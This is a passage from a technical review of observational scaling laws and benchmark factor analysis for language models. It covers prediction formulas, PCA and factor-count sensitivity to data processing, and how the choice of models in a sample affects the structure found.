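Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas, so anyone can reproduce a prediction. One formula predicts accuracy on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They excluded GSM8K from the input benchmarks and fitted the formula to models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B. The table shows the formula applied to Llama-2 70B, which was trained with ten times as much compute as Llama-2 7B.

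| Benchmark | Llama-2 70B's score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.698 | 5.03 | 3.51 |
| ARC-C | 0.673 | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| HellaSwag | 0.873 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Winogrande | 0.837 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.449 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| XWinograd | 0.825 | −2.39 | −1.97 |
| HumanEval | 0.299 | 2.58 | 0.77 |
| Constant | | | −4.77 |

The last column adds up to about 0.4. Since 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁴) is about 0.60, the formula predicts that Llama-2 70B will solve 60% of the problems. The corresponding formula for prompts without reasoning predicts 17%. For Llama-2 7B, the predictions are 16% with reasoning and 6% without. The predicted gain from chain-of-thought prompting therefore grows from 10 percentage points for the 7B model to 43 for the 70B model.

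The formula for prompts without reasoning also shows how much families differ in efficiency. By this formula, the largest BLOOM model is equivalent to a Llama-2 model trained with about a ninth of BLOOM's compute, while Phi-2 is equivalent to a Llama-2 model trained with about 27 times Phi-2's compute. The estimate for Phi-2 excludes the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

### Three tests on stronger models

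Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. Where possible, they compared its mean squared error with that of scaling laws based on training compute or model size.

The first test was on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. It used four tasks that earlier researchers had labeled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two language tasks, the law was fitted to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and used to predict the performance of the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, the compute limit was cut to a quarter of that and GSM8K was removed from the inputs, because many of the 47 models were already near-perfect at arithmetic.

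On all four tasks, accuracy followed a smooth S-curve, and the capability vector predicted the stronger models' accuracy with a much lower squared error than training compute did. The apparent suddenness may come from having too few models, since a steep curve looks like a jump when only five models are spread over several orders of magnitude. On another task, transcribing text into phonetic symbols, the law predicted the rise but not its exact course. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the input benchmarks may not cover that skill well.

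For agents, they used two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top-scoring 10% of models. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, although these models scored more than 10 points above any model used for fitting. Still, a good prediction for one or two models could be luck. In a harder test that held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the law predicted the trend correctly but underestimated the strongest models.

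In the third test, Ruan and colleagues examined whether techniques applied after pretraining will still help larger models. They tested chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning (here, five) and combines their answers. On GSM8K, they fitted separate curves with and without each technique, again using 47 models to predict 30 stronger ones. The capability vector predicted their performance better than training compute did. The benefit of chain-of-thought grew much more with scale than that of self-consistency, which by the published formulas adds only about 1 point to Llama-2 7B's accuracy and 6 to Llama-2 70B's. The capability vector's advantage was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where compute also predicted performance reasonably well.

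These errors may be slightly optimistic, because Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because they performed well in the experiments. But the choice of cutoff does not seem to explain the result. When they varied the cutoff on the emergent tasks, predictions from three components had a much lower overall error than predictions from compute or model size in seven of eight set-ups.

A researcher with a new benchmark can run a subset of the 47 models. Ruan and colleagues searched for the set of families whose capability vectors should give the smallest prediction error. This search doesn't require knowing the target task. Using twelve models chosen this way, they predicted the effects of the prompting techniques about as accurately as with all 47. Randomly chosen sets gave much worse predictions, even with more models.

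### The preregistered predictions

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas accurately predicted the new models' scores on the emergent tasks. They also gave reasonable forecasts for GSM8K and were again more accurate than predictions based on compute, but the predictions for prompts without reasoning were somewhat inaccurate.

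The test on models released after the formulas were fixed is stronger evidence than the original tests, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit those models. However, it covers only four months, and its base models are much like the ones used to fit the formulas. Ruan and colleagues also fitted new laws to three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, and again found that these extrapolated better than laws based on compute. They left out other new benchmarks that were too hard for the existing models or too similar to the benchmarks used as inputs.

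### Predicting models that do not exist yet

Ruan and colleagues' method needs a model's scores on standard benchmarks, so it cannot tell a developer whether a larger model is worth training. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, developed a method for that purpose. They model each skill k of a model with s parameters and t training tokens as

θ_k = α_f,k + β_k1 log(s) + β_k2 log(t) + β_k3 log(s) log(t)

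The intercept α_f,k represents how efficiently a family produces the skill. The slopes are the same for every family, unlike in Ruan and colleagues' second equation. A new family therefore adds only one unknown per skill, and the benchmark scores of its smallest model are enough to estimate these unknowns. Because size and training data enter the equation separately, two models with equal compute can have different strengths.

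Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 model families. They hid all but the smallest model in a family and predicted the performance of the larger ones. Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, including one that predicted principal components from compute. It also did as well as or better than a version that modeled every benchmark separately, which suggests that summarizing the benchmarks with a few shared skills loses little useful information.

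The results had a natural interpretation with three skills. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, knowledge depended on both size and training data, and instruction tuning strongly improved instruction following. But with two skills, instruction following merged into the others, and with four, that interpretation no longer held.

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 285 models and added prediction intervals. Their method treats each family's efficiency as a random draw from a common distribution, so it can express uncertainty about a family with few models. They chose four skills because a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters improved sharply up to three and leveled off after four. To make the skills interpretable, they required each skill to have one benchmark that measures it alone,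 such as MATH for mathematics, so the labels are partly assumptions. The models come from 170 families, fewer than two per family on average, so most families provide little evidence about whether the shared slopes are right.

Cai and colleagues criticize Ruan and colleagues for using a separate scaling coefficient for each combination of model family and benchmark, which they say leads to poor predictions. That description fits the ordinary compute law better than the observational one. In the observational law, each family has one slope per capability, and predictions for a model with known scores do not use those slopes.

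Forecasters can also predict performance from release date instead of compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six ways to forecast benchmark scores. The best method fitted a line from release date to the first principal component, then a logistic curve from that component to the benchmark score. Replacing the component with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, worked almost as well. A good overall measure of capability may therefore matter more for forecasting than the use of PCA.

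The logistic curve is another source of error, because scores on some tasks level off early or fall as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns the shape of the curve from the training histories of open models. Its mean error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. But it needs accuracies and losses from earlier in a model's training, which outsiders rarely have for proprietary models.

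### Reasoning models and effort beyond pretraining

Pretraining compute has become a less complete measure of the effort behind a model, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and the models use more compute when they answer. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that developers pay for training once but for inference compute on every query.

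Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how well pretraining compute still predicts what models can do. They used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, including recent families such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a logistic curve to the 98th percentile of accuracy at each level of pretraining compute. The curve estimates the accuracy a developer can achieve at that level with good post-training.

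Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, however, newer models kept exceeding the curve. They also found that base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A law based on pretraining compute therefore has its largest errors on the skills that post-training improves.

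This affects the second of Ruan and colleagues' three equations, but not necessarily the other two. A reasoning model's benchmark scores already include the effects of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so they can still predict its score on another task. However, the analyst has to use the same reasoning effort for the inputs and the target, and treat each effort setting as a separate model. The input benchmarks also need to be harder, because GPT-4 already scored 95% on HellaSwag and 96% on ARC-C in Ruan and colleagues' data, which leaves almost no room to distinguish its successors.

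Ruan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or heavier use of inference compute. BenchPress's accuracy on models from 2026 suggests that benchmarks still overlap after the shift to reasoning models, but it does not test this law.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested one simple use of inference compute, sampling many answers to the same question. They predicted the probability p that a model solves each MATH problem on a single attempt. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which they averaged over problems. The calculation has to be done for each problem because models with the same average accuracy can gain different amounts from repeated sampling. A model with a 10% chance on every problem would solve 65% of them at least once in ten attempts, while a model with a 20% chance on half the problems and none on the rest would solve only 45%. The method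 was accurate for the three larger models they held out. None of those models was trained to reason at length, and repeated sampling is different from one long chain of reasoning.

### When the spacing between models matters

A capability score ranks models and also sets the distances between them, and some conclusions depend on those distances. One example is *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which studies how well language models can communicate concepts to one another in words, such as whether a story's world is coherent or a joke has a distinctive comic voice. The study used 1,270 concepts and 14 models from five families, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters.

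Their capability score came from 240 judgments that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a negation. For each concept, they plotted each model's agreement with the consensus of the other models against this score, then fitted a straight line and a logistic curve. They called a concept "rising" if the line fitted better. If the curve fitted better, they compared its ceiling with the models' performance on simple, checkable rules. They called a concept "bounded" if its ceiling was clearly lower, meaning that larger models of the same kind would probably not master it. They classified 884 concepts as rising, 65 as bounded, and the other 321 as having reached the threshold.

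Spangher and colleagues' method predicted performance fairly well. When they left out the most capable model for each concept and predicted its result, the median error was 0.062, or about 9% of the true value, compared with 0.149 when they used the average of the other models as the prediction. Their rule for choosing between a line and a logistic curve did not help, since using the logistic curve for every concept reduced the error to 0.051.

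The classifications were much less stable. When the researchers replaced their capability score with the first principal component of the same test's five sub-scores, 30% of the classifications changed and the number of bounded concepts fell from 65 to 12, even though the two measures ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). The four strongest models spanned a range of only 0.13 on the new measure, compared with 0.42 on the old one. A small improvement among those models looks like a plateau when they are far apart on the axis but like a continuing rise when they are close together. When the researchers spaced the models equally by rank, 273 concepts became bounded.

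Measurement noise alone had a smaller effect, giving between 46 and 100 bounded concepts. GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than any of the 14, still fell below the threshold on all 65 bounded concepts, which gives some independent support for the original classification. But this result doesn't establish how many concepts are bounded or show that any one spacing of the models is correct. Forecasts for the next stronger model depend much less on the spacing than claims about where a curve will end do.

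### Causes and unfamiliar models

An observational scaling law can forecast one benchmark from others without identifying what causes good performance. In the worked example, XWinograd has a negative weight, so raising Llama-2 70B's XWinograd score by 10 points would lower its predicted GSM8K accuracy from 60% to about 54%. There is no reason to think that better multilingual understanding makes a model worse at arithmetic. The regression estimates only three weights, one per component, and the loadings spread them over seven correlated benchmarks, so an individual benchmark's weight has little meaning.

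The same caution applies to Ruan and colleagues' conclusion that programming ability drives agent performance, which they base on HumanEval's large weight. Developers who train their models on a lot of code may also train them to use tools, and either could improve agent performance. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models on different amounts of code. Ruan and colleagues say that their laws do not carry over directly to decisions about pretraining.

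The method also assumes that a new model's benchmark scores reflect the same abilities as those of the models used for fitting. If MMLU questions leaked into Llama-2 70B's training data and raised its score by 10 points, its predicted GSM8K accuracy would rise from 60% to 72%, with no change in its mathematical ability. Training a model for a narrow purpose could also break the usual relationship between its benchmark scores and its performance on other tasks. If the target task depends on something the input benchmarks do not measure, such as reliability if it varies independently of capability, adding more models will not make the forecasts accurate.

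## How do normalization and other data-processing choices change the count?

Ruan and colleagues extracted the three components in their scaling laws from a table of scores they had already processed. Every analyst has to decide whether to rescale the columns, how to treat scores near 0% or 100%, and what to put in the empty cells. For the same set of models, these decisions can change the number of dimensions an analysis finds from one to several, or the reverse.

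### Centering and rescaling

Suppose that six benchmarks are uncorrelated, and that models' scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points on the first and 5 on each of the others. The first benchmark then has a variance of 625 and the other five have 25 each, for a total of 750. Without rescaling, the first component from PCA explains 625/750, or 83%, of the variance. This component is just the first benchmark, though it could be mistaken for a dominant general factor. Rescaling every benchmark to a variance of 1 reduces the first component's share to one sixth, or 17%.

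Ruan and colleagues did not rescale their columns because most of the scores already lay between 0 and 1. But benchmarks with the same possible range can have very different spreads. In the scores they published for base models, MMLU has a standard deviation of about 18 points and TruthfulQA about 6, so MMLU has roughly nine times the variance. TruthfulQA contributes less than 3% of the total variance. Three components could therefore explain 97% of the variance and still miss most of the variation specific to truthfulness. If the columns were rescaled to have equal variance, TruthfulQA would contribute one eighth of the total.

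Rescaling can also amplify noise. If models' true scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement noise has the same, half of the column's variance is noise. Rescaling gives this column as much weight as one that separates the models well.

Skipping the centering step distorts the count more. If scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the average squared score is 60² + 10² = 3,700, and about 97% of it (3,600) comes from the mean. An uncentered analysis will therefore find a first component that accounts for about 97% of the sum of squares but reflects only the typical score of 60, even when the benchmarks are uncorrelated.

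Analysts can also center too much by subtracting each model's average score to compare profiles of strengths and weaknesses. This removes the general factor from the data. If 12 benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.675, the subtraction eliminates the large first eigenvalue, leaves eleven equal ones, and raises the effective dimensionality from 2 to 11.

### Floors, ceilings and chance

In Ruan and colleagues' data, OPT-125M scores 26% on MMLU and OPT-66B scores 27%. Both are close to the 25% expected from guessing, since MMLU questions have four options. On HellaSwag, the same two models score 31% and 76%. The floor on MMLU scores hides this large difference between them, and an easy benchmark hides differences between strong models because they all score near the maximum.

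A mix of easy and hard benchmarks can produce a false second factor, which may be quite large. Suppose models are spread evenly along a single ability. On three easy benchmarks, scores climb steadily from 0% to 100% across the weaker half of the models and stay at 100% for the stronger half. On three hard benchmarks, scores stay at 0% for the weaker half and climb steadily to 100% across the stronger half. The easy and hard benchmarks correlate at only 0.6. PCA gives a first component with 80% of the variance and a second with 20%. The second has an eigenvalue of 1.2, so the Kaiser criterion would keep it.

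Replacing scores with ranks raises that correlation to 0.86 and cuts the second component to 7%. It cannot eliminate the component, because no transform can separate models that all have full marks. Ranking also discards the sizes of the gaps between models' scores, which some conclusions depend on.

The logit, log(s/(100 − s)), keeps the distances between scores but stretches them near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors and adds 0.70 to the logit, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41. The logit also magnifies noise near the ends. On a test with 250 questions, one more correct answer moves a model by 0.016 if it had half of them right, and by 0.70 if it had 248 right. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the analyst has to substitute a slightly lower score. Substituting 99.9% instead of 99.5% moves the model by 1.6, which is further than the distance from 50% to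 80%. The exact curve seems to matter little for predicting hidden scores, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared seven transforms and got almost the same error from the logit, the similar probit curve, and ranks.

Multiple-choice scores also need to be corrected for guessing. The usual correction is (B − c)/(1 − c), where B is the accuracy as a fraction and c is the chance level. This correction is linear, so on its own it does not change any correlations. However, it doubles the spread of scores on a two-option test, which matters if the analyst does not rescale them.

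Kearns combined the correction with the logit, starting from a formula that psychologists use for single test questions:

B = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β the difficulty of the task and α how sharply accuracy rises with ability. Solving for ability gives

θ = β + (1/α) log[(B − c)/(1 − B)].

The constants α and β just shift and stretch the column, so only the logarithm changes the relative spacing of the scores. The logarithm is undefined for a model at or below chance, so the analyst again has to choose a substitute value.

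### Missing scores

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 and half the scores on the second are missing at random, dropping the models with gaps still gives a correlation of about 0.5. Filling the gaps with the column average lowers it to 0.35. Filling them with predictions from the first benchmark raises it to 0.63, because the filled-in scores lie exactly on the regression line. More elaborate methods such as Soft-Impute share this upward bias, since they fill the gaps with values that fit a few components perfectly.

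The method of handling missing scores hardly affects Ruan and colleagues' result, because their table was nearly complete, but it matters a great deal when three quarters of a table is empty. Dropping models with missing scores avoids both biases only if the gaps are unrelated to the scores, which is doubtful when developers choose which results to publish.

### Questions or whole benchmarks

Single questions are noisy, and adding them up removes much of the noise. If 100 questions all correlate with one another at 0.1, the first component of a PCA on the questions explains 11% of the variance. If the same questions are split into two benchmarks of 50, the benchmark totals correlate at 0.85, and the first component of a PCA on the two totals explains 92%.

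The grouping can also change smaller components. Sha and Zhao found that a second component shrank from 26% of the variance to 5% when they analyzed single questions. Floor and ceiling effects are also extreme for single questions. If 90% of models answer one question correctly and 10% answer another correctly, the correlation between the two cannot exceed about 0.11, even if every model that solves the hard question also solves the easy one. A PCA of right and wrong answers therefore tends to sort questions by difficulty.

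### Nineteen subtasks, and one factor or three

Kearns tested several of these choices on the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for BIG-Bench Hard. The leaderboard gives each model a single score, but Kearns used the detailed results to recover accuracies on 19 subtasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. Of 4,576 models, 181 had missing results. Kearns found no link between the gaps and a model's size, date or performance, and dropped those models, leaving 4,395.

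The subtasks had a mean pairwise rank correlation of 0.64. The correlations ranged from 0.11, between a sports quiz and a puzzle about who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks about remembering the attributes of listed objects.

Kearns suspected that the general factors in earlier studies were mostly a stand-in for model size. To remove size, he fitted a logistic curve from the logarithm of the parameter count to accuracy on each subtask and kept the residuals. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in a subtask. Among the residuals, the mean correlation was 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis supported six factors instead of five, although the sixth barely passed. (With thousands of models, random eigenvalues hardly exceed 1, so parallel analysis will accept quite small factors.)

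Model size accounts for some of the overlap between subtasks, but a mean correlation of 0.48 across 19 subtasks still means that the first component explains at least half of the variance. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale because it omits the amount of training data.

Kearns then fitted four factor models with five factors each. Two used raw accuracies and two used the chance-corrected logit. One model in each pair also let the factors depend on the logarithm of the parameter count. Kearns calls the model with both the logit and this dependence the structured capabilities model. The shares in the table are of the variance that the subtasks have in common, so they are not directly comparable with the shares in a PCA. RMSEA measures misfit, so lower is better.

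| Scores | Size term | Largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | – | 0.089 |
| Logit | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Logit | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The logit transform alone replaced one factor of 72% with factors of 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding the size term afterward changed almost nothing. The table therefore does not support Kearns's conclusion that including size is what shows the dominant factor to be illusory.

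The size term did improve two other statistics, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which measure how probable a statistical model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. With the logit, the Akaike criterion fell from 222,038 to 218,743. This is good evidence that parameter count helps predict the scores, but it doesn't show how many factors there are.

Three sizeable factors also don't rule out a strong general one. Factor analysts usually rotate their factors to make them easier to interpret, which leaves the fit unchanged but redistributes the variance. For example, if six benchmarks form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.8 within a group and 0.6 between groups, the unrotated components explain 73% and 13% of the variance. A standard rotation called varimax, which looks for factors that each load strongly on a few benchmarks, turns them into two factors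 that explain 43% each, so neither looks dominant. Kearns's models also allow the factors to correlate. They probably do, because all three large factors in the final model rise with LLM size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each.

The interpretation of the three factors is also open to dispute. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning that requires some understanding of meaning, and the third as keeping track of a situation over many steps. But the first rises in fairly small models, the second in larger ones, and the third mostly in the largest. Easy, medium and hard tests of a single ability would rise in the same order. The logit transform reduces this effect, but it cannot recover differences between models that all score at chance.

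### Kearns's prediction test

Kearns also compared the structured capabilities model with the PCA step of an observational scaling law by using each to predict scores on each of the 19 subtasks from the other 18. For each target subtask, Kearns estimated five factors, or five principal components, from the other subtasks, fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of target scores, and predicted the highest 20%.

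The average squared error on the logit scale was 1.156 with the factors, 1.473 with the components, and 3.561 with parameter count alone. The factors did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but their advantage over the components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Comparing the methods subtask by subtask is more sensitive, but with Kearns's published errors the difference is still not significant (p ≈ 0.18).

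One subtask, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret, because the factors came from logit scores and included information about size, while the components came from raw scores alone. The test does not show which of these differences helped, or whether separating out measurement noise did.

### Eight skills from 60 models

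Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found a much higher count, eight factors, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, revised in June 2026. They ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks, averaged each score over three prompts, and standardized the scores for each task. They then used principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis that replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with an estimate of how much variance that task shares with the others. The method computes factors from the altered matrix, uses them to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change. After a varimax rotation, the eight factors, which they call skills, include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, and social and ethical judgment.

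The gap between eight skills and one general factor comes mostly from the rotation and the rule for counting factors, not from the choice of factor analysis over PCA. With 44 tasks, both methods give a general factor nearly the same share of the variance, but the rotation spreads that share over several factors, as in the example with two groups. The counting rule combined the Kaiser criterion, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, with a target of 85% of the variance. Even in a random table with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 eigenvalues exceed 1. If one general factor held half of the variance and the rest were noise, about seven other eigenvalues would still exceed 1, making eight in total. Those eight would cover only about 70% of the variance, short of the target, so the real table probably does contain more than one dimension. Parallel analysis would have given a better estimate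 of how many.

Maimon and colleagues tested whether their eight-factor solution was stable. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or vanished. With nine or ten, the original eight survived with modest changes and the new factors were redundant. All eight also reappeared when they removed a random 30% of the models, and removing any single task made almost no difference. These tests show that the procedure gives similar factors on similar data, but not that the factors are skills, since differences in difficulty or format would be just as stable. In fact, Maimon and colleagues report that easy, saturated tasks cluster in the first factor while harder ones form separate factors, and that classification and text-generation tasks mostly load on different factors.

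The two factors most closely related to safety are among the least well supported. The strongest positive loading on the social and ethical judgment factor is 0.38, for a test of recognizing toxic comments, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance in that test. On the factor for truthful instruction following, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above the average. The squared scores on a standardized factor add up to about 60 across 60 models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro contributes 27 of that, so nearly half of the variation on the factor comes from the difference between it and the other models.

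Maimon and colleagues also compared their method with PCA by checking both against Chatbot Arena ratings. For the 13 models with ratings, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.28 for the equivalent PCA score. But a plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86.

The PCA figure may also be an artifact of averaging. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the mean of eight standardized components correlates at only 0.35 with the first. Even if the first component matched the ratings perfectly, the average would match them poorly. A fair comparison would have used the first component alone. The uncertainty is also large with only 13 models. A 95% interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

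The skills predict scores on familiar tasks. Maimon and colleagues used 12 well-chosen tasks to reconstruct a new model's standardized scores on all 44, with a mean squared error of about 0.1, compared with about 1 for guessing the average. When they derived the skills from 48 earlier models and applied them to newer ones, the error rose to between 0.32 and 0.42. They interpret this as newer models changing along the existing skills, but a new dimension would also raise the error.

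### Checks to report

The full list of eigenvalues is the most useful thing to publish, together with the numbers of models and benchmarks. From these a reader can recalculate the first component's share of the variance and the effective dimensionality, and run a parallel analysis if the table is complete. The analyst should also report each column's standard deviation, the share of cells that hold measured scores, and the share of scores near chance or near the maximum. On a two-option test with 250 questions, a score below about 56% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

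The analyst should next repeat the count with and without rescaling, on raw scores, logits and ranks, and with more than one way of handling missing scores. The random tables in a parallel analysis should have the same gaps as the real table, filled in the same way, because filling gaps itself creates correlations. For prediction, the analyst should estimate component weights and missing scores from the training models alone, as Ruan and colleagues did. An analyst who rotates the factors should also publish the unrotated eigenvalues and the correlations between factors. A dimension that appears under only one treatment may still be real, but the analyst then has to explain why that treatment suits the data.

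Analysts should also check whether a proposed dimension of truthfulness or safety remains after they remove the most extreme model, and whether the benchmarks that define it differ in difficulty and format. If the benchmarks are too similar, a shared floor effect or scoring method could produce the same factor.

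## How does the choice of models change the structure?

Two groups of models can give different numbers of dimensions even when the benchmarks and the data processing are the same. This is because the correlation between benchmarks depends on how widely the models in a group differ in ability and how closely they are related. Studies have used groups ranging from four leading models to more than 4,000 public ones, so some apparent changes in the structure of AI capabilities may only be due to changes in the sample.

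### Narrower samples have weaker correlations

Suppose six benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.8 across a broad sample of models because they all depend on one shared ability. That ability then accounts for 0.8 of each standardized benchmark's variance, and benchmark-specific factors, including noise, account for the other 0.2. If we keep only models of similar strength, so that the variance of the shared ability falls to a quarter of what it was, the shared part falls to 0.2 while the specific part stays at 0.2. The correlation is the shared part divided by the total, so it falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. Selecting models this way lowers the first component's share of the variance from 83% to 58% and raises the effective dimensionality from 1.4 to 2.7, without any change to the models or benchmarks themselves.

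Statisticians call this range restriction. If the original correlation is r and the shared variance shrinks to a fraction u of its old value, the new correlation is

ur / (ur + 1 − r).

Selecting only the stronger models can easily cut the variance in ability to a quarter. If ability follows a normal distribution, the top quarter of models have about 24% of the full variance, and the top tenth have about 17%.

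Predictions from the shared ability are as accurate, in points, in the narrow sample as in the broad one. If scores in the broad sample have a standard deviation of 15 points, the specific part has a standard deviation of 6.7 points in both samples. But scores in the narrow sample have a standard deviation of only 9.5 points, so an error of the same size is larger relative to the differences between models.

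### Thousands of models, far fewer independent ones

Many of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of the same few base models. Kearns counts 64 distinct architectures among the 4,576 models on the leaderboard when it closed to submissions in March 2025. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) identifies the base model for 3,360 of them, including 332 that came from Qwen2.5-14B.

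A sample of related models carries less information than the same number of independent models. For estimating an average, n models in equal groups of m carry as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. If the leaderboard's 4,576 models formed 64 equal groups with a ρ of 0.5, they would carry as much information as about 126 independent models.

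Parallel analysis treats every row as independent, so it can keep too many factors. For the 19 subtasks that Kearns analyzed, the largest eigenvalue of a random table is about 1.1 with 4,395 rows and about 1.8 with 126 rows. A small factor that passes the lower threshold could be a peculiarity of a few popular base models.

Copies also affect which differences between models the first component captures. If a leaderboard had 500 near-copies of each of two base models, almost all of the variance would lie along the line between the two, so the first component would explain close to 100% of the variance on any set of benchmarks. It would describe how those two models differ, even if one was better at mathematics and the other at everything else.

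Ilić and Gignac tried to remove near-copies before looking for a general factor. They used a clustering algorithm to drop redundant models, which, along with some smaller exclusions, reduced the set from 3,862 to 2,415. They then made a sample of 1,599 by judging how distinct each model was, mainly from its name and size, and a sample of 591 by dropping models with similar names and equal parameter counts. All three samples gave very similar results, so near-copies do not seem to explain the general factor. However, models with different names can share a base model, so even the sample of 591 may include many related models.

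Jin and colleagues ran a separate PCA on the descendants of each of the eight most common base models and measured the distances between the spaces defined by the first three components. The spaces for five base models, three Qwen and two Llama models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, were within 0.03 of one another, where 0 means identical. The spaces for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B were all at least 0.23 away from those five. A PCA of the whole leaderboard blurs these differences, which can make predictions less accurate. When Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B, they predicted them more accurately from that group alone than from the whole leaderboard.

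An analyst can test for dependence by leaving models out. Dropping one model at a time shows little if copies of that model stay in the table. Dropping a whole family tests whether the structure, or a prediction based on it, holds for an unseen lineage, but how strict the test is depends on how the analyst defines a family. Cai and colleagues treat Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as two families because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. Leaving out only one of them would keep a very close relative in the data. Ruan and colleagues avoided this particular problem by studying only base models.

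Dropping a developer is a stricter test than dropping a model family, since companies reuse data and methods across families. It also shows whether a result depends on one company, which is a real possibility in small tables. For example, 11 of Krakauer's 39 models come from Anthropic and 10 from OpenAI. But it cannot remove what all developers have in common, such as training on much of the same web text.

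### BenchScope's 22 benchmarks

In *BenchScope*, from March 2026, Sha and Zhao calculated the effective dimensionality of 22 benchmarks, usually with a separate column for each question or task. The table shows ten of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Columns | Models | Effective dimensionality | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, instruct version | 1,140 | 126 | 33.0 | 14.7% |
| BigCodeBench, complete version | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | 16.5% |
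| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 34.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 | 36.4% |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 494 | 195 | 5.9 | 33.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24 | 188 | 4.4 | 41.8% |
| AgentBench | 5 | 25 | 2.2 | 60.0% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, six scores | 6 | 4,576 | 1.7 | 75.6% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 81.0% |
| GAIA (general assistants) | 3 | 3,098 | 1.2 | 91.1% |

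The rows are not directly comparable. GAIA has only three columns, so its effective dimensionality could not exceed 3, and Sha and Zhao estimate that scoring tasks as right or wrong roughly doubles the figures. The ranking of benchmarks was more stable than the figures. With 300 tasks and 50 models for each benchmark, BigCodeBench still ranked above SWE-bench Verified and BFCL, with effective dimensionalities of 19.7, 7.5 and 1.5 respectively. But cutting BigCodeBench's sample from 153 models to 10 reduced its effective dimensionality from 29 to 7.

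Smaller components depend more on which models are in the sample. Sha and Zhao repeatedly split BigCodeBench's models into random halves and compared the components from each half. The correlation between halves averaged 0.86 for the first component and 0.69 for the second, and correlations were below 0.5 from the third onward. BigCodeBench's second component mostly separates models specialized for code from general-purpose ones, so it would presumably shrink in a sample without code models. On SWE-bench Verified, the second component separates agents built before 2025 from later ones.

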